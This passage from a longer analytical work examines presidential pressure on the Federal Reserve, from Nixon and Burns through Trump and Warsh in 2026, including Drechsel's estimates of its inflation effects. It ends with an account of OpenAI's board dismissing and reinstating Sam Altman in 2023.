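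The method therefore assumes that Nixon's contacts with Burns in late 1971 were mostly political and that they led to easier money. A reader who thinks Burns eased only out of conviction will reject that assumption, and the results cannot be used to refute that view because they depend on the assumption. The results estimate what presidential pressure does to the economy if the usual account of 1971 is right.

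### Lower interest rates and higher prices

Drechsel estimates that a shock bringing 10 extra contacts in one quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point. The extra contacts fade over two years. Prices rise slowly and are about 4 percent higher after several years. Output, government spending and the deficit show no clear change, and neither does unemployment when he uses it in place of output.

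To express this in terms of Nixon's behavior, Drechsel imagines a president who exerts half as much pressure for six months. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in the second half of 1971, and half of that is 17, or 1.7 times the shock of 10. The effect on prices is then

1.7 × 4% = 6.8%

spread over about a decade. Drechsel calls this a simplified calculation because it treats all 17 contacts as the result of pressure. If the president would have had the average 3 contacts a quarter anyway, only 11 are extra, and the effect is 1.1 × 4 percent, or 4.4 percent. The calculation may also count some pressure twice. A shock in one quarter leads to further contacts in the next, so some of the second quarter's contacts are already part of the effect of the first quarter's shock.

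Even the larger figure is small compared with the inflation of the 1970s. The same arithmetic applied to all 34 of Nixon's contacts gives a price increase of 13.6 percent, while prices roughly doubled between 1971 and 1981. Most of that inflation must have had other causes or come from later pressure. Drechsel estimates that pressure added to inflation under Johnson, Nixon, Ford and Carter but played almost no part under Clinton.

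Drechsel finds the strongest evidence of pressure under Ford and Carter, although he admits that the written record for them is thinner than for Nixon. He quotes Ford telling Congress in 1974 that the Fed chairman had personally assured him that money and credit would expand enough to meet the economy's needs. He also cites a suggestion, noted by the Romers, that Burns kept policy easy early in Carter's presidency in the hope of being reappointed. Drechsel's method also detects some pressure under Obama, but he thinks this result may instead reflect the Fed's unusual measures after the 2008 financial crisis. If so, the results for Ford and Carter may also reflect things other than pressure.

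Drechsel also compared his shocks with the Romers' series of unexplained changes in monetary policy and found that political pressure accounts for just under 7 percent of the variation. By this estimate, the Fed has often departed from its usual behavior, but seldom because of presidential pressure.

### Publicity and expected inflation

Drechsel got quite different results when he used similar methods to estimate the effects of an ordinary easing of the same size. Output rose by about 2 percent after two years, and the rise in prices disappeared within a few quarters. He thinks the results differ because people form different expectations when they can see a president pressing the Fed.

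Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, her comments on an earlier draft at a conference, explains the idea with a relation much like Nordhaus's:

output gap = *s* × (inflation − expected inflation)

where *s* measures how strongly output responds to a surprise. Suppose the Fed lets inflation rise from 3 to 5 percent. If people still expect 3, output rises by 2 × *s*. If they have read that the president is pressing the chairman and have come to expect 5, output does not rise at all, and the country gets only the inflation. In Handlan's phrase, the news "ruined the surprise".

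Drechsel tested this with a long-running survey of professional forecasters. Five or six years after a pressure shock, they expected inflation about 4 percentage points higher than before, compared with about 1 point after an ordinary easing. They also disagreed more. He then counted articles about presidential pressure on the Fed in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. When he required the shock to also increase this coverage, prices rose by more than 8 percent for the same cut in interest rates, about twice as much as without that requirement.

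This explanation does not fit the Nixon case neatly. Much of the pressure in late 1971 was secret, including the stern letter and the telephone calls about the discount rate, and Drechsel accepts that secret pressure should work like any other easing. Two of the July 1971 headlines he quotes also reported a widening rift between Nixon and Burns and described them as at odds. Such coverage is unlikely to have made readers expect that Burns was about to give Nixon what he wanted.

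Drechsel finds that expected inflation begins to rise only about three years after a political pressure shock, and that newspaper coverage also increases with a delay of several years. He suggests that people start to ask about political pressure once inflation is plainly high. *Fortune* published its story about Burns and the White House in July 1974, which roughly fits the delay he estimates. But forecasters also raise their predictions when actual inflation rises, whatever its cause. By 1974, food prices, oil and the end of price controls gave them reason to expect more inflation even if they had never heard of Nixon's letters.

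### Weak points in the estimate

Drechsel assumes part of the price increase by requiring prices to rise in the first two quarters. This is odd because monetary policy usually takes much longer to affect inflation. Handlan recommended imposing the requirement after four quarters instead, and Drechsel got similar results when he did. The requirement also does not apply to later years, when most of the estimated increase occurs.

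The estimated later increase in prices depends heavily on 1971. With the sign restrictions alone, the estimated effect is centered near zero after three quarters and is very uncertain. Adding the narrative restriction produces a lasting rise. Drechsel rightly takes this as proof of how much the historical evidence contributes, but it also means that much of the argument depends on six months of one presidency.

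To reduce this dependence, he added restrictions based on Johnson's pressure on Martin in late 1965 and on the easing of early 1967, and again found a strong and lasting effect on prices. These cases add only limited support, because Martin raised the discount rate in 1965 despite Johnson's pressure, and Johnson's heavy spending would have raised prices in 1967 anyway.

Drechsel also tried simpler methods that use only part of his evidence. The table compares them with his main estimate.

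| Method | Interest rates | Prices | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | About 1 point lower | About 4% higher after several years | No clear change |
| Sign restrictions without the 1971 episode | Lower at first, by assumption | Near zero after three quarters | Very uncertain |
| Contacts only, with no restrictions from history | About half a point lower after a year, then higher | 4 to 5% higher after several years | No clear change |
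| Late 1971 only, without the contacts | No clear fall | Gradual rise, positive after two years | Higher, but mostly not statistically significant |

The third method is the most reassuring because it doesn't assume that prices rise or that 1971 was special, and it still produces a similar increase in prices after a jump in contacts. But because it doesn't use the history, there is less reason to interpret that jump as pressure.

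The main estimate is very uncertain. Drechsel mostly relies on 68 percent credible intervals, which have a 68 percent chance of containing the true effect if the model is right. At several points after the shock, the whole interval for prices lies above zero. But if the lower end is only just above zero, there is still nearly a one-in-six chance that pressure did not raise prices. Economists who use this method commonly report 68 percent intervals, but researchers in many other fields would ask for 90 or 95 percent. When Drechsel treated the contacts as an imperfect sign of hidden pressure, which he estimated separately, the results were about as uncertain as before.

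He also reports a weaker effect on prices when he leaves out the years before the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951. He reads this as a sign that those years contain useful information, since the Fed was less independent then. A president who pressures the modern Fed might therefore do less damage than the 7 percent figure suggests.

The most obvious objection is that Nixon also closed the gold window and froze wages and prices in the same quarter of 1971 in which his contacts with Burns peaked. To address this, Drechsel left out the contacts and looked for any shock that had been the main source of inflation in late 1971. That shock raised prices only briefly and increased output strongly, unlike the pressure shock. In another test, he counted only one-on-one contacts, reasoning that advisers such as Kissinger usually attended talks about the dollar. Prices responded faster, though the estimates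 were less precise.

Neither test rules out the effect of the price freeze. The freeze delayed inflation from late 1971 to 1973 and 1974, so a search for whatever was pushing prices up in 1971 would probably miss that effect. Nixon and Burns also discussed exchange rates in private. Their meeting of 29 October 1971 covered Zijlstra's secret mission as well as the money supply.

Handlan raised the same concern about oil. She pointed out that the method could attribute inflation from oil to Nixon's pressure in 1971, and suggested preventing this by adding a restriction that the oil embargo caused an inflation shock in 1973. Drechsel added oil prices to his list of variables, and the results did not change. This is a weaker safeguard than her restriction, because it does not rule out that error.

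Her other suggestion concerned early 1972. She noted that the Romers, in work published in 2023, identify the first quarter of that year as a time when the FOMC chose to ease because it thought unemployment was too high and that reducing it was worth some risk of inflation. If this change in the committee's own preferences explains the easing, then some of the effect Drechsel attributes to Nixon came from the FOMC instead.

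The evidence for Drechsel's finding that pressure raises prices is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase. Prices rose after pressure in nearly all versions of his analysis, including some that did not assume they would. His 7 percent estimate depends on one episode, a generous count of contacts and a period that includes the 1940s.

### The missing boom

Abrams, like most people who have written about Nixon and Burns, thinks that easy money helped produce a boom in time for the election. The economy grew by more than 5 percent in 1972. But Drechsel finds no gain in output from political pressure, and the column on his earlier draft mentioned some periods in which output fell. If he is right, Nixon's pressure raised prices but did not help produce the 1972 boom.

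The two views conflict less than they seem to. Drechsel found no boom, but his estimates for output are too imprecise to exclude a large gain or a large loss. They are also averages over 84 years that include the Depression and a world war. When he looked at late 1971 alone, output rose afterwards, though not by enough to rule out chance.

Burns may also have contributed less to the boom than people suppose. A recovery was under way before the disputed easing began, and Nixon had cut taxes and sped up spending. Given the usual lags, the easing would not have had its full effect on output until after the election.

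Drechsel also considers reasons other than expected inflation why easier money might fail to raise output. Pressure on the Fed might lead companies to change their prices more often, so that more of any new spending raises prices instead of output. He mentions a model by William Witheridge in which a central bank, to avoid a takeover, gives the government some of what it wants. In that model, inflation rises and output hardly changes. The July 1971 threat to enlarge the Board was this kind of takeover threat.

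A president may still gain from pressure that does not raise total output. Drechsel points out that lower interest rates make mortgages cheaper, which some voters will notice long before inflation. Nixon's Gallup approval rating rose during 1972, reaching 62 percent around the election. However, he also visited China and the Soviet Union that year, and no one can say how much of the rise came from cheaper credit.

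### How markets reacted to Trump's posts

Diaries are of little use for measuring a president's public pressure. Between 2018 and 2020, Donald Trump repeatedly attacked the Fed on Twitter for keeping interest rates too high. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019) used his posts to test whether investors believed he could influence the Fed. A later version by Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2023) had the same main findings.

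They looked at federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the federal funds rate in a future month, so their prices show what investors expect the rate to be. Twitter timestamped each post to the second, which let the researchers compare prices just before and just after it. If investors had thought the Fed immune to pressure, the posts should not have moved prices.

On average, each of Trump's posts lowered the expected rate by 0.26 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The Fed usually changes its rate by 25 basis points at a time, so this is equivalent to a cut becoming about 1 percentage point more likely. The effect was larger for longer contracts, which suggests that investors expected Trump's influence to last. Contracts that expired before the Fed's next meeting barely moved, which is consistent with the posts mattering only through the Fed's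 decisions. Together, the posts lowered expected rates by 10 basis points for the nearer contracts and 27 for the most distant ones.

Measured over a full day, the average effect grew to 2.15 basis points per post and the totals to 64 and 115. Investors may need time to absorb a post, but other news can also affect the full-day change, so the short window gives the safer estimate.

These figures measure what investors believed, and investors may have been wrong about the Fed. Bianchi and colleagues therefore used the market reactions in their own vector autoregression and found that interest rates did fall in the months after the posts, by much more than the immediate reaction. Stock prices, output and inflation tended to rise afterwards, which they argue would be strange if Trump had merely been complaining when the economy was weakening and the Fed would have cut rates anyway. They also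 examined three earlier cases of public pressure and found that interest rates fell considerably after criticism from Johnson and Ronald Reagan, but not after criticism from George H. W. Bush's administration, possibly because the Fed wanted to display its independence.

Investors have continued to react this way. Central Banking's *Markets bet on cuts when Trump threatens Powell* reports a finding by Barry Eichengreen and three colleagues that people on the betting site Polymarket bet more on rate cuts whenever Trump threatened to dismiss Fed chairman Jerome Powell.

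The Twitter results do not fit well with Drechsel's account of publicity. Trump's pressure was highly visible, so if visible pressure makes people expect inflation, lenders should have demanded higher interest on long-term loans to the government. Instead, Treasury yields fell within minutes of the posts, even on 30-year bonds, much as they would after an ordinary easing. Drechsel might reply that expectations take years to respond, or that a few basis points are too small a change to alarm anyone. It may also matter that lenders in 2018 had seen three decades of fairly stable prices, whereas Burns eased in 1971 after several years of high inflation, when people had much less reason to trust that the Fed would stop it.

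## Presidents and the Fed after Burns, 1977 to 2026

Congress rewrote parts of the Federal Reserve Act in November 1977, while Burns was still chairman. The Federal Reserve Reform Act required the Fed to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". It also made permanent the regular hearings on money growth that Congress had started in 1975, and required the Senate to vote separately on the choice of chairman. In October 1978 the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act, usually called Humphrey-Hawkins, required the Fed to submit a written report twice a year setting out its plans and explaining how they related to the president's economic goals.

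These laws made the chairman more accountable to Congress, which can help a chairman who wants to resist the president. They probably would not have stopped Burns from easing monetary policy in 1971. With unemployment at 6 percent, he could have defended the easing as a step toward maximum employment. The Senate would easily have confirmed him in a separate vote on the chairmanship, since members of both parties admired him. Having to report to Congress can even add to the pressure for easy money, as it did when Burns was preparing to testify in February 1972.

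Congress also did not say whether a president could demote a chairman to ordinary governor, and it did not regulate private contact between the two.

### An order in the White House library

Paul Volcker recounted the best-known later case of private pressure in his memoir *Keeping At It* (2018), written with Christine Harper. In the summer of 1984, with Ronald Reagan running for reelection, Volcker was called to the White House library for a meeting. Reagan sat silent while his chief of staff, James Baker, told Volcker, "The president is ordering you not to raise interest rates before the election." Volcker was stunned and walked out without answering. He later guessed that they had met in the library because it probably had no recording system.

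Volcker knew the order had no legal force, but he had not been planning to raise rates, so nobody can tell whether he would have defied it. The federal funds rate fell from more than 11.5 percent in August to about 10 percent in October. Volcker kept the meeting from his colleagues, and the public learned of it 34 years later from his recollection alone. Eccles, by contrast, had gone to the press in 1951, which made it much harder for Truman to keep up the pressure.

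Reagan had more success through appointments. On 24 February 1986 four governors he had appointed outvoted Volcker, four to three, to cut the discount rate. Volcker threatened to resign. By the end of the day he had persuaded the majority to wait until Germany and Japan could cut their rates too, which they did in March. Governors' staggered 14-year terms are supposed to prevent a president from gaining a majority in five years, but governors often leave early for better-paid work. In this case Volcker's reputation protected the Fed more than its rules on terms did.

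### Clinton's silence and the announcements of 1994

George H. W. Bush's administration publicly pressed the Fed for lower rates, and Bush later blamed its chairman, Alan Greenspan, for his defeat in 1992. Robert Rubin, Bill Clinton's economic adviser and later his Treasury Secretary, persuaded Clinton not to comment on monetary policy. Rubin reasoned that a president's complaints could make lenders fear inflation and so raise the long-term interest rates that matter most to home buyers and companies.

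Between February 1994 and February 1995 the Fed doubled the federal funds rate from 3 to 6 percent, and during that period the Democrats lost both houses of Congress. Clinton complained about the Fed in private but not in public, and he twice reappointed Greenspan, a Republican. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Has Called Warsh Repeatedly Since He Became Fed Chair* (2026), presidents from Clinton through Barack Obama avoided pressing the Fed publicly. By the 1980s most of the White House's contact with the chairman already went through the Treasury Secretary. No law required these practices, and they lasted as long as presidents thought they were in their interest.

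The Fed also began to disclose more about its decisions at the same time. On 4 February 1994 it first announced a policy change on the day of the decision. Until then, traders worked out what the FOMC had decided by watching the Fed buy and sell securities. Since 2002 the announcement has named everyone who voted and stated what any dissenters wanted instead. The minutes now come out after three weeks and full transcripts after five years, and the chair holds a press conference after every meeting.

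In December 1971 Nixon and Shultz knew the FOMC's decision more than six weeks before the public did. A friendly chairman could now tell a president about a decision only hours before its announcement. Publicity also has a drawback, however: Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman after 1993, when they learned that the Fed would publish transcripts. Disclosure also covers only what happens at meetings. If Burns had promised Nixon faster money growth in 1996 instead of 1971, the Fed's disclosures would have revealed the committee's easing but not his promise.

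### Powell's first round with Trump

Donald Trump chose Jerome Powell as chairman in 2017. He broke Clinton's rule in July 2018, when he told CNBC he was not happy about rising rates. The Fed raised them again in September and December. Trump asked advisers whether he could fire Powell, and in August 2019 he asked on Twitter whether Powell or the Chinese president was the "bigger enemy". Powell said the law gave him a four-year term and he intended to serve it.

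Trump never tried to use the removal rule, so in that sense it held. It is less clear whether his pressure affected policy. The Fed cut rates three times in 2019, as Trump wanted, but the cuts were easy to defend on other grounds because inflation was below the 2 percent target and his trade war was slowing the economy.

Powell was much more open about private contact with the president than Burns had been. When he met Trump at the White House in November 2019, the Fed issued a statement the same day saying that he had not discussed his expectations for policy, except to stress that it would depend on incoming data. He also logged telephone calls. In a letter published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), four Democratic senators point to a May 2019 entry showing an apparently unscheduled call from 4:42 to 4:47 p.m. Anyone who suspected that Trump had influenced a rate decision could at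 least check when the two had spoken.

### Miran's two jobs

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon resumed his attacks. On 17 April he wrote that Powell's "termination cannot come fast enough". That day a Reuters report by Dan Burns cited the Wall Street Journal as saying that Trump had discussed firing Powell for months, including with Kevin Warsh, a former governor who might replace him. Warsh advised Trump to let Powell finish his term. Four days later Trump called Powell a "major loser". Shares and the dollar fell, long-term interest rates rose, and the next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. He continued to threaten it, but Powell served as chairman until his term ended in May 2026, so the courts have still not decided whether a president can take away the chairmanship.

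Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor, gave Trump a more conventional opening when she resigned in August 2025 with less than six months of her term left. He nominated Stephen Miran, who chaired his Council of Economic Advisers. Miran took unpaid leave from that job instead of resigning, on the ground that the Fed term would end in January. The Senate confirmed him by 48 votes to 47 on 15 September, and he voted at an FOMC meeting that began the next day.

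Congress had removed the Treasury Secretary from the Board in 1935 to keep members of the administration from voting on interest rates. The law also requires governors to devote their entire time to the Board's business, but it does not plainly rule out leave from another post. The Senate could have insisted that Miran resign from the White House, but it did not. That separation therefore failed, though with little effect on policy. Miran had one vote in twelve and used it openly. In October 2025 he wanted a larger cut than the committee made, and in April 2026 he wanted a cut when it made none (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). His White House job was public knowledge, so his colleagues and investors could discount what he said. He left that job in February 2026 and stayed at the Fed until Warsh took his seat in May.

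### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

On 25 August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor whom President Joe Biden had appointed. No president had tried to remove a governor before. The head of the federal housing finance agency had accused her of describing two homes as her main residence in mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Cook denied fraud and sued. On 26 August Trump told his Cabinet that he would have a majority on the Board "very shortly". Such a majority could outvote the chair on the discount rate, approve or reject the appointment of Reserve Bank presidents, and remove sitting ones.

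Lower courts let Cook keep working, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove her while the lawsuit continues, according to the Associated Press's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook* (2026). Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that the court ruled in another case that day that laws protecting the heads of independent agencies from dismissal are unconstitutional. Six of the nine justices overturned a precedent from 1935 but made an exception for the Fed. Chief Justice John Roberts, who when he was a young White House lawyer had studied the Fed chairman's tenure, wrote the opinion.

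The ruling gave Cook only limited protection. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), the court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations amount to "cause". The court said in a footnote that Trump could try again if he gave Cook adequate notice and a chance to respond. In October he set up a committee of inquiry to do that. Its three members all work for his administration: Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, who had been a leading candidate for Fed chair; Andrea Lucas, who leads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for Labor Secretary.

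The committee scheduled Cook's hearing for 6 November, then moved it to December. On 17 November her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, refused on her behalf and called the panel a façade for a decision Trump had already made. The administration has said it may go ahead without her and draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. In early December Cook was still a governor, her lawsuit was unresolved, and the committee had yet to make its recommendation. If it finds cause and Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to rule on the meaning of "for cause", which Congress has left undefined since the Fed was founded.

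Trump had long had reason to want the seat. He had appointed Warsh and two other governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, so one more appointment would bring his total to four of the board's seven governors.

### The investigation of Powell

In a video released on 11 January 2026, Powell said that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his Senate testimony about the renovation of the Fed's headquarters. He called the testimony a pretext and said the real reason was that the Fed had set interest rates based on the evidence instead of following the president's preferences.

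A criminal investigation gets around the for-cause removal rule in two ways. A conviction, or perhaps an indictment, would give the president cause to remove an official, and the expense and fear might persuade the official to resign first. Nixon never threatened Burns with anything so serious.

A federal judge and a Republican senator protected Powell. In March, Judge James Boasberg threw out the subpoenas after finding that their main purpose was to press Powell to lower rates or leave. Thom Tillis, who sat on the Senate Banking Committee, refused to support any Fed nominee until the matter was settled, which was enough to block the nomination of Powell's successor. Pringle (2026), in *Everyone was wondering what Trump wanted more*, described Trump as choosing between seating his new chairman smoothly and punishing Powell. The department closed the investigation in late April but reserved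 the right to reopen it, and the nomination went ahead.

Tillis had this power because Powell had made the threat public. He was also freer to use it because he was not running for reelection. Another senator in his place might have let the nomination through.

Chairs normally leave the Fed when their term as chair ends, but Powell stayed on as a governor, as Eccles had after Truman did not reappoint him as chair in 1948. Trump said he did not care, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says He Doesn't Care If Powell Remains on Fed Board* (2026). But Trump cannot fill the seat while Powell holds it, and Powell's term on the Board runs until January 2028.

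### Choosing Warsh

Trump was unusually open about wanting the next chair to support lower interest rates. In December 2025 he questioned Warsh at the White House for 45 minutes and pressed him on whether he could be trusted to do so, according to FXStreet's *Trump eyes Warsh and Hassett as top contenders to replace Powell* (2025). He announced the nomination in January 2026. In February he told NBC News that Warsh would not have got the job if he had wanted to raise rates, as Bloomberg's *Trump Says Warsh Would've Lost Fed If He Pledged Rate Hike* (2026) reports. He also said the Fed was independent "in theory".

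Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, told the Senate before the vote in May that Trump was installing "sock puppets" to help him before the midterm elections. Warsh had told the committee in April that the Fed's independence was "up to the Fed", and that elected officials did not threaten it by stating their views on interest rates. The Senate confirmed Warsh. It has voted separately on the chairmanship since 1977, and this time Trump had also stated his terms publicly. Neither the separate vote nor Trump's statement changed the result, since a party that controls the Senate rarely rejects its own president's choice.

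Warsh took the oath on 22 May in the East Room, where Nixon had joked with Burns about lower interest rates. Trump said he wanted Warsh to be "totally independent" and told him, "Don't look at me, don't look at anybody."

### Warsh's votes and Trump's calls

Warsh inherited inflation well above the Fed's 2 percent target, made worse by the war with Iran. At his first meeting, in June, the committee voted 12–0 to leave rates unchanged. He also dropped forward guidance, the Fed's hints about its next moves. In July the committee held rates again, but three members voted for an increase. On 16 September it raised the federal funds rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, its first increase in three years.

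On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, the Federal Open Market Committee voted ten to two to hold rates. Governor Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, wanted another increase. Gioino notes that a governor and a Reserve Bank president had not dissented on the same side since 1992, and that consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in the year to September. The economist Laura Ullrich told Gioino that none of the inflation data had improved since the September meeting. Warsh said the committee wanted to see whether its "monetary medicine" was working. Investors expect an increase on 9 December, after the election, but most of the committee accepted the delay and there is no evidence that the election caused it.

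The Wall Street Journal reported in early August that Trump was calling Warsh in bursts, several times over a few days and then not for a while. He asked how the war and artificial intelligence were affecting the economy. One person familiar with the calls said Trump had not mentioned interest rates since Warsh's confirmation. On 10 August Trump said he had spoken to Warsh only once, briefly (Central Banking, *Trump downplays reports of regular calls with Warsh*).

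Five weeks later, just after the September increase, Trump gave a different account. He told reporters that he had discussed the vote with Warsh and advised him, "You might as well vote with the Board because it's not going to matter." International Business Times' *Trump Claims he Discussed Interest Rates With Fed Chair* (2026) quotes this remark from the official transcript. Trump added that he had told Warsh to do what he wanted.

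None of Warsh's five published calendars, from May to September, lists a call or meeting with Trump. They do list other officials, and Yang, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, counted three breakfasts with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June. The Fed now specifies on its website that the calendars cover scheduled interactions, which would exclude unscheduled calls from the president. Warsh declined to discuss any contacts with Trump at his first press conference and at a Senate hearing in July, where he said, "I don't have anything for you." In their letter of 19 August, the four senators asked him to list any such contacts and publish an account of them.

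On 3 December, days before a meeting at which the Fed was expected to raise rates again, Trump said that Warsh had called him that morning to praise the economy. According to ABC News' *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* (2026), he then joked that, unfortunately, Warsh would now say rates had to go up. The Fed declined to comment. The call came during the period before each meeting when officials customarily avoid public comment on monetary policy, though the custom does not cover private conversations.

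Powell listed his calls voluntarily, and Warsh, his successor, ended the practice. It was the only safeguard designed specifically against back-channel pressure, and of the safeguards presidents have tested since 2018, it was the easiest to remove because no law required it.

### What colleagues and markets can see

Nixon's most effective methods in 1971 were private. Burns's colleagues could object to easier money, and some did, but they did not know what he had told the president and could not ask whether the policy was Burns's own. Trump attacked Powell and Cook publicly, so Powell could appeal to the country, Tillis could hold up a nomination, judges could examine the evidence, and Cook could sue.

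Public attack can also make an official less willing to give way, because any concession will look like surrender. Powell, like Cook, had more to lose by seeming weak than by offending Trump. The danger is that an official under attack might keep rates too high to show that they haven't given in. Cook's dissent in October surprised Ullrich, and a cynic could say that it suited her, since she is telling the courts that Trump wants her out over interest rates. But Hammack, whom nobody was trying to remove, voted the same way.

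Outsiders have much less to go on when a president and a Fed chair are friends. A judge can review a letter of dismissal but not a private call asking how the economy is doing, and investors cannot react to a call they have not heard about. After the July meeting, short-term Treasury yields fell and long-term yields rose, which the Wall Street Journal took as a sign that investors expected slightly looser policy and a little more inflation later. The calls were not reported until a week afterwards, so investors were reacting to Warsh's press conference. Economists would expect this pattern if lenders began to doubt the Fed. In 2018 and 2019, by contrast, even 30-year yields fell after Trump's posts. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and Warsh's decision to give fewer hints could have unsettled the bond market by itself.

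The votes suggest that the committee is a stronger check than it was under Burns. From 1970 to the 1972 election, nearly all dissenters wanted tighter money and did not get it. In July 2026 three members asked for a rate increase, and in September the whole committee made one. Governors used to follow the chair almost automatically, but *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026) dates the breakdown of that norm to 2024. Without the norm, it is harder for a president to steer policy through one person. Trump seems to have noticed, since he has excused Warsh for the September increase, blamed the rest of the committee, and is still trying to replace one of its members.

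### The argument for more presidential influence

The White House says that Trump respects the Fed's independence and is only using his right to speak. His spokesman Kush Desai told the Wall Street Journal that the president was giving Warsh "the space he needs". Trump himself went further in December 2025, saying the chair should consult him on interest rates because "I'm a smart voice and should be listened to."

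Miran made a more developed case in a 2024 paper for the Manhattan Institute, before he joined the administration. He and Dan Katz argued that the Fed was neither accountable to voters nor free of politics. In their view, its decisions affected everyone's mortgage and job, and it had taken on bank regulation and huge purchases of securities, yet voters could not remove the people responsible. They proposed shortening governors' terms and letting the president dismiss governors at will. In exchange, they wanted more power for the Reserve Banks and a four-year ban on governors moving to the executive branch, to stop them from courting a president for their next job. Critics cited the proposed ban against Miran when he took leave from the White House to sit on the Board.

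The Fed's record gives this argument some force. Inflation passed 9 percent in 2022 under a chairman whom nobody accused of obeying the White House. There is also a constitutional argument that officials who carry out the law should answer to the elected president. In June, six justices accepted that argument for every agency except the Fed. Critics of the exception question why a banking regulator should be exempt from a rule that now applies to a consumer regulator.

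Defenders of the Fed reply that it already answers to elected officials. Congress sets its goals and can change them, the chair testifies twice a year, and every governor needs the consent of both the president and the Senate. A president who could dismiss governors at will would control the timing of policy as well as its aims, and Nixon's interest in timing is well documented. Trump demanded rate cuts through 2026 while inflation stayed above the target and rose. Defenders argue that if the Fed had obeyed him, it would later have had to raise rates further, and more people would have lost their jobs.

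Miran and Katz are right that formal independence doesn't keep politics out, as the Burns case shows. But their remedy would have made the problem worse in that case. If Nixon could have fired Burns, he would not have needed the friendship, the leaks or the letters, and Hayes's objections would have been the only resistance left.

### Is Warsh another Burns?

Commentators compared Powell with Burns throughout 2025, usually as a warning of what would happen if he gave in to Trump. But Trump resembled Nixon more than Powell resembled Burns. Like Nixon, Trump wanted lower rates, floated threats and considered how to change the majority on the Board. Powell had more in common with Martin in 1965 than with Burns. He had no close friendship with Trump to protect, recorded their conversations and publicized the worst of the pressure.

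Warsh resembles Burns more closely. Trump asked about interest rates before choosing him, praises him as an outside economic adviser, and calls him privately. Warsh's father-in-law, Ronald Lauder, has been a friend of Trump's for decades. If Trump's account of the December call is accurate, Warsh flatters him, as Burns flattered Nixon. Trump tells the public that Warsh wants to do the right thing but has a difficult board, much as Burns told Nixon that he might lose control of his own board.

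Warsh's policy has so far been very different from Burns's. Burns eased in the year before an election, when the economy was already recovering, while Warsh presided over a rate increase seven weeks before one. Burns also had price controls to hide the effects of easy money, whereas in 2026 inflation is visibly too high. There is no evidence that Warsh has promised Trump anything. Some former officials hoped his friendship with Trump would help him tighten. Meade told the Wall Street Journal she had expected it to give him room to lead the Fed toward higher rates, though his July press conference made her less sure. Powell's critics say his distance made the conflict worse, and that a chairman can let a president feel heard without conceding anything.

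That hope is reasonable, but Burns had it too. He thought staying close to Nixon would let him protect the Fed and teach the president some economics, and he partly succeeded on exchange rates. His conduct in his first seven months would not have settled the question either, because he was then publicly defying Nixon over wages and prices. The easing that damaged his reputation came more than a year later.

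People who want to judge Warsh will have less evidence than those who judged Burns. Nixon's tapes and Burns's diary eventually showed what the two men had said to each other. Trump makes many of his calls on a personal cellphone, and so far only Trump has described what he and Warsh said about interest rates. He has also contradicted himself about how often they speak.

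## What AI company boards could and could not do, 2023 to 2026

No AI company has a board with the legal standing of a central bank. The closest equivalents are bodies that founders set up to put a public purpose ahead of profit. Charters and contracts protect these bodies, rather than an act of Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, each have one. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within five days it agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had removed him agreed to leave.

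### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept full control. The directors' duty was to the mission of building AGI that benefits all of humanity, and the company warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation. In November 2023 the board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its chairman and OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four of them could dismiss Altman without showing cause, a power no president has had over a Fed governor.

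On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

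But OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft's computers or its own researchers, and the board had not secured the support of Microsoft or the researchers. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, but on Sunday night it named Emmett Shear, a technology executive, as interim CEO. Within hours Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

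Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary. The departing directors won agreement that Altman and Brockman would stay off the board at first and that outside lawyers would investigate what had happened.

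Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. According to Toner, he had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. In October 2023 two executives brought the directors documents and screenshots to support similar complaints. Toner said the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

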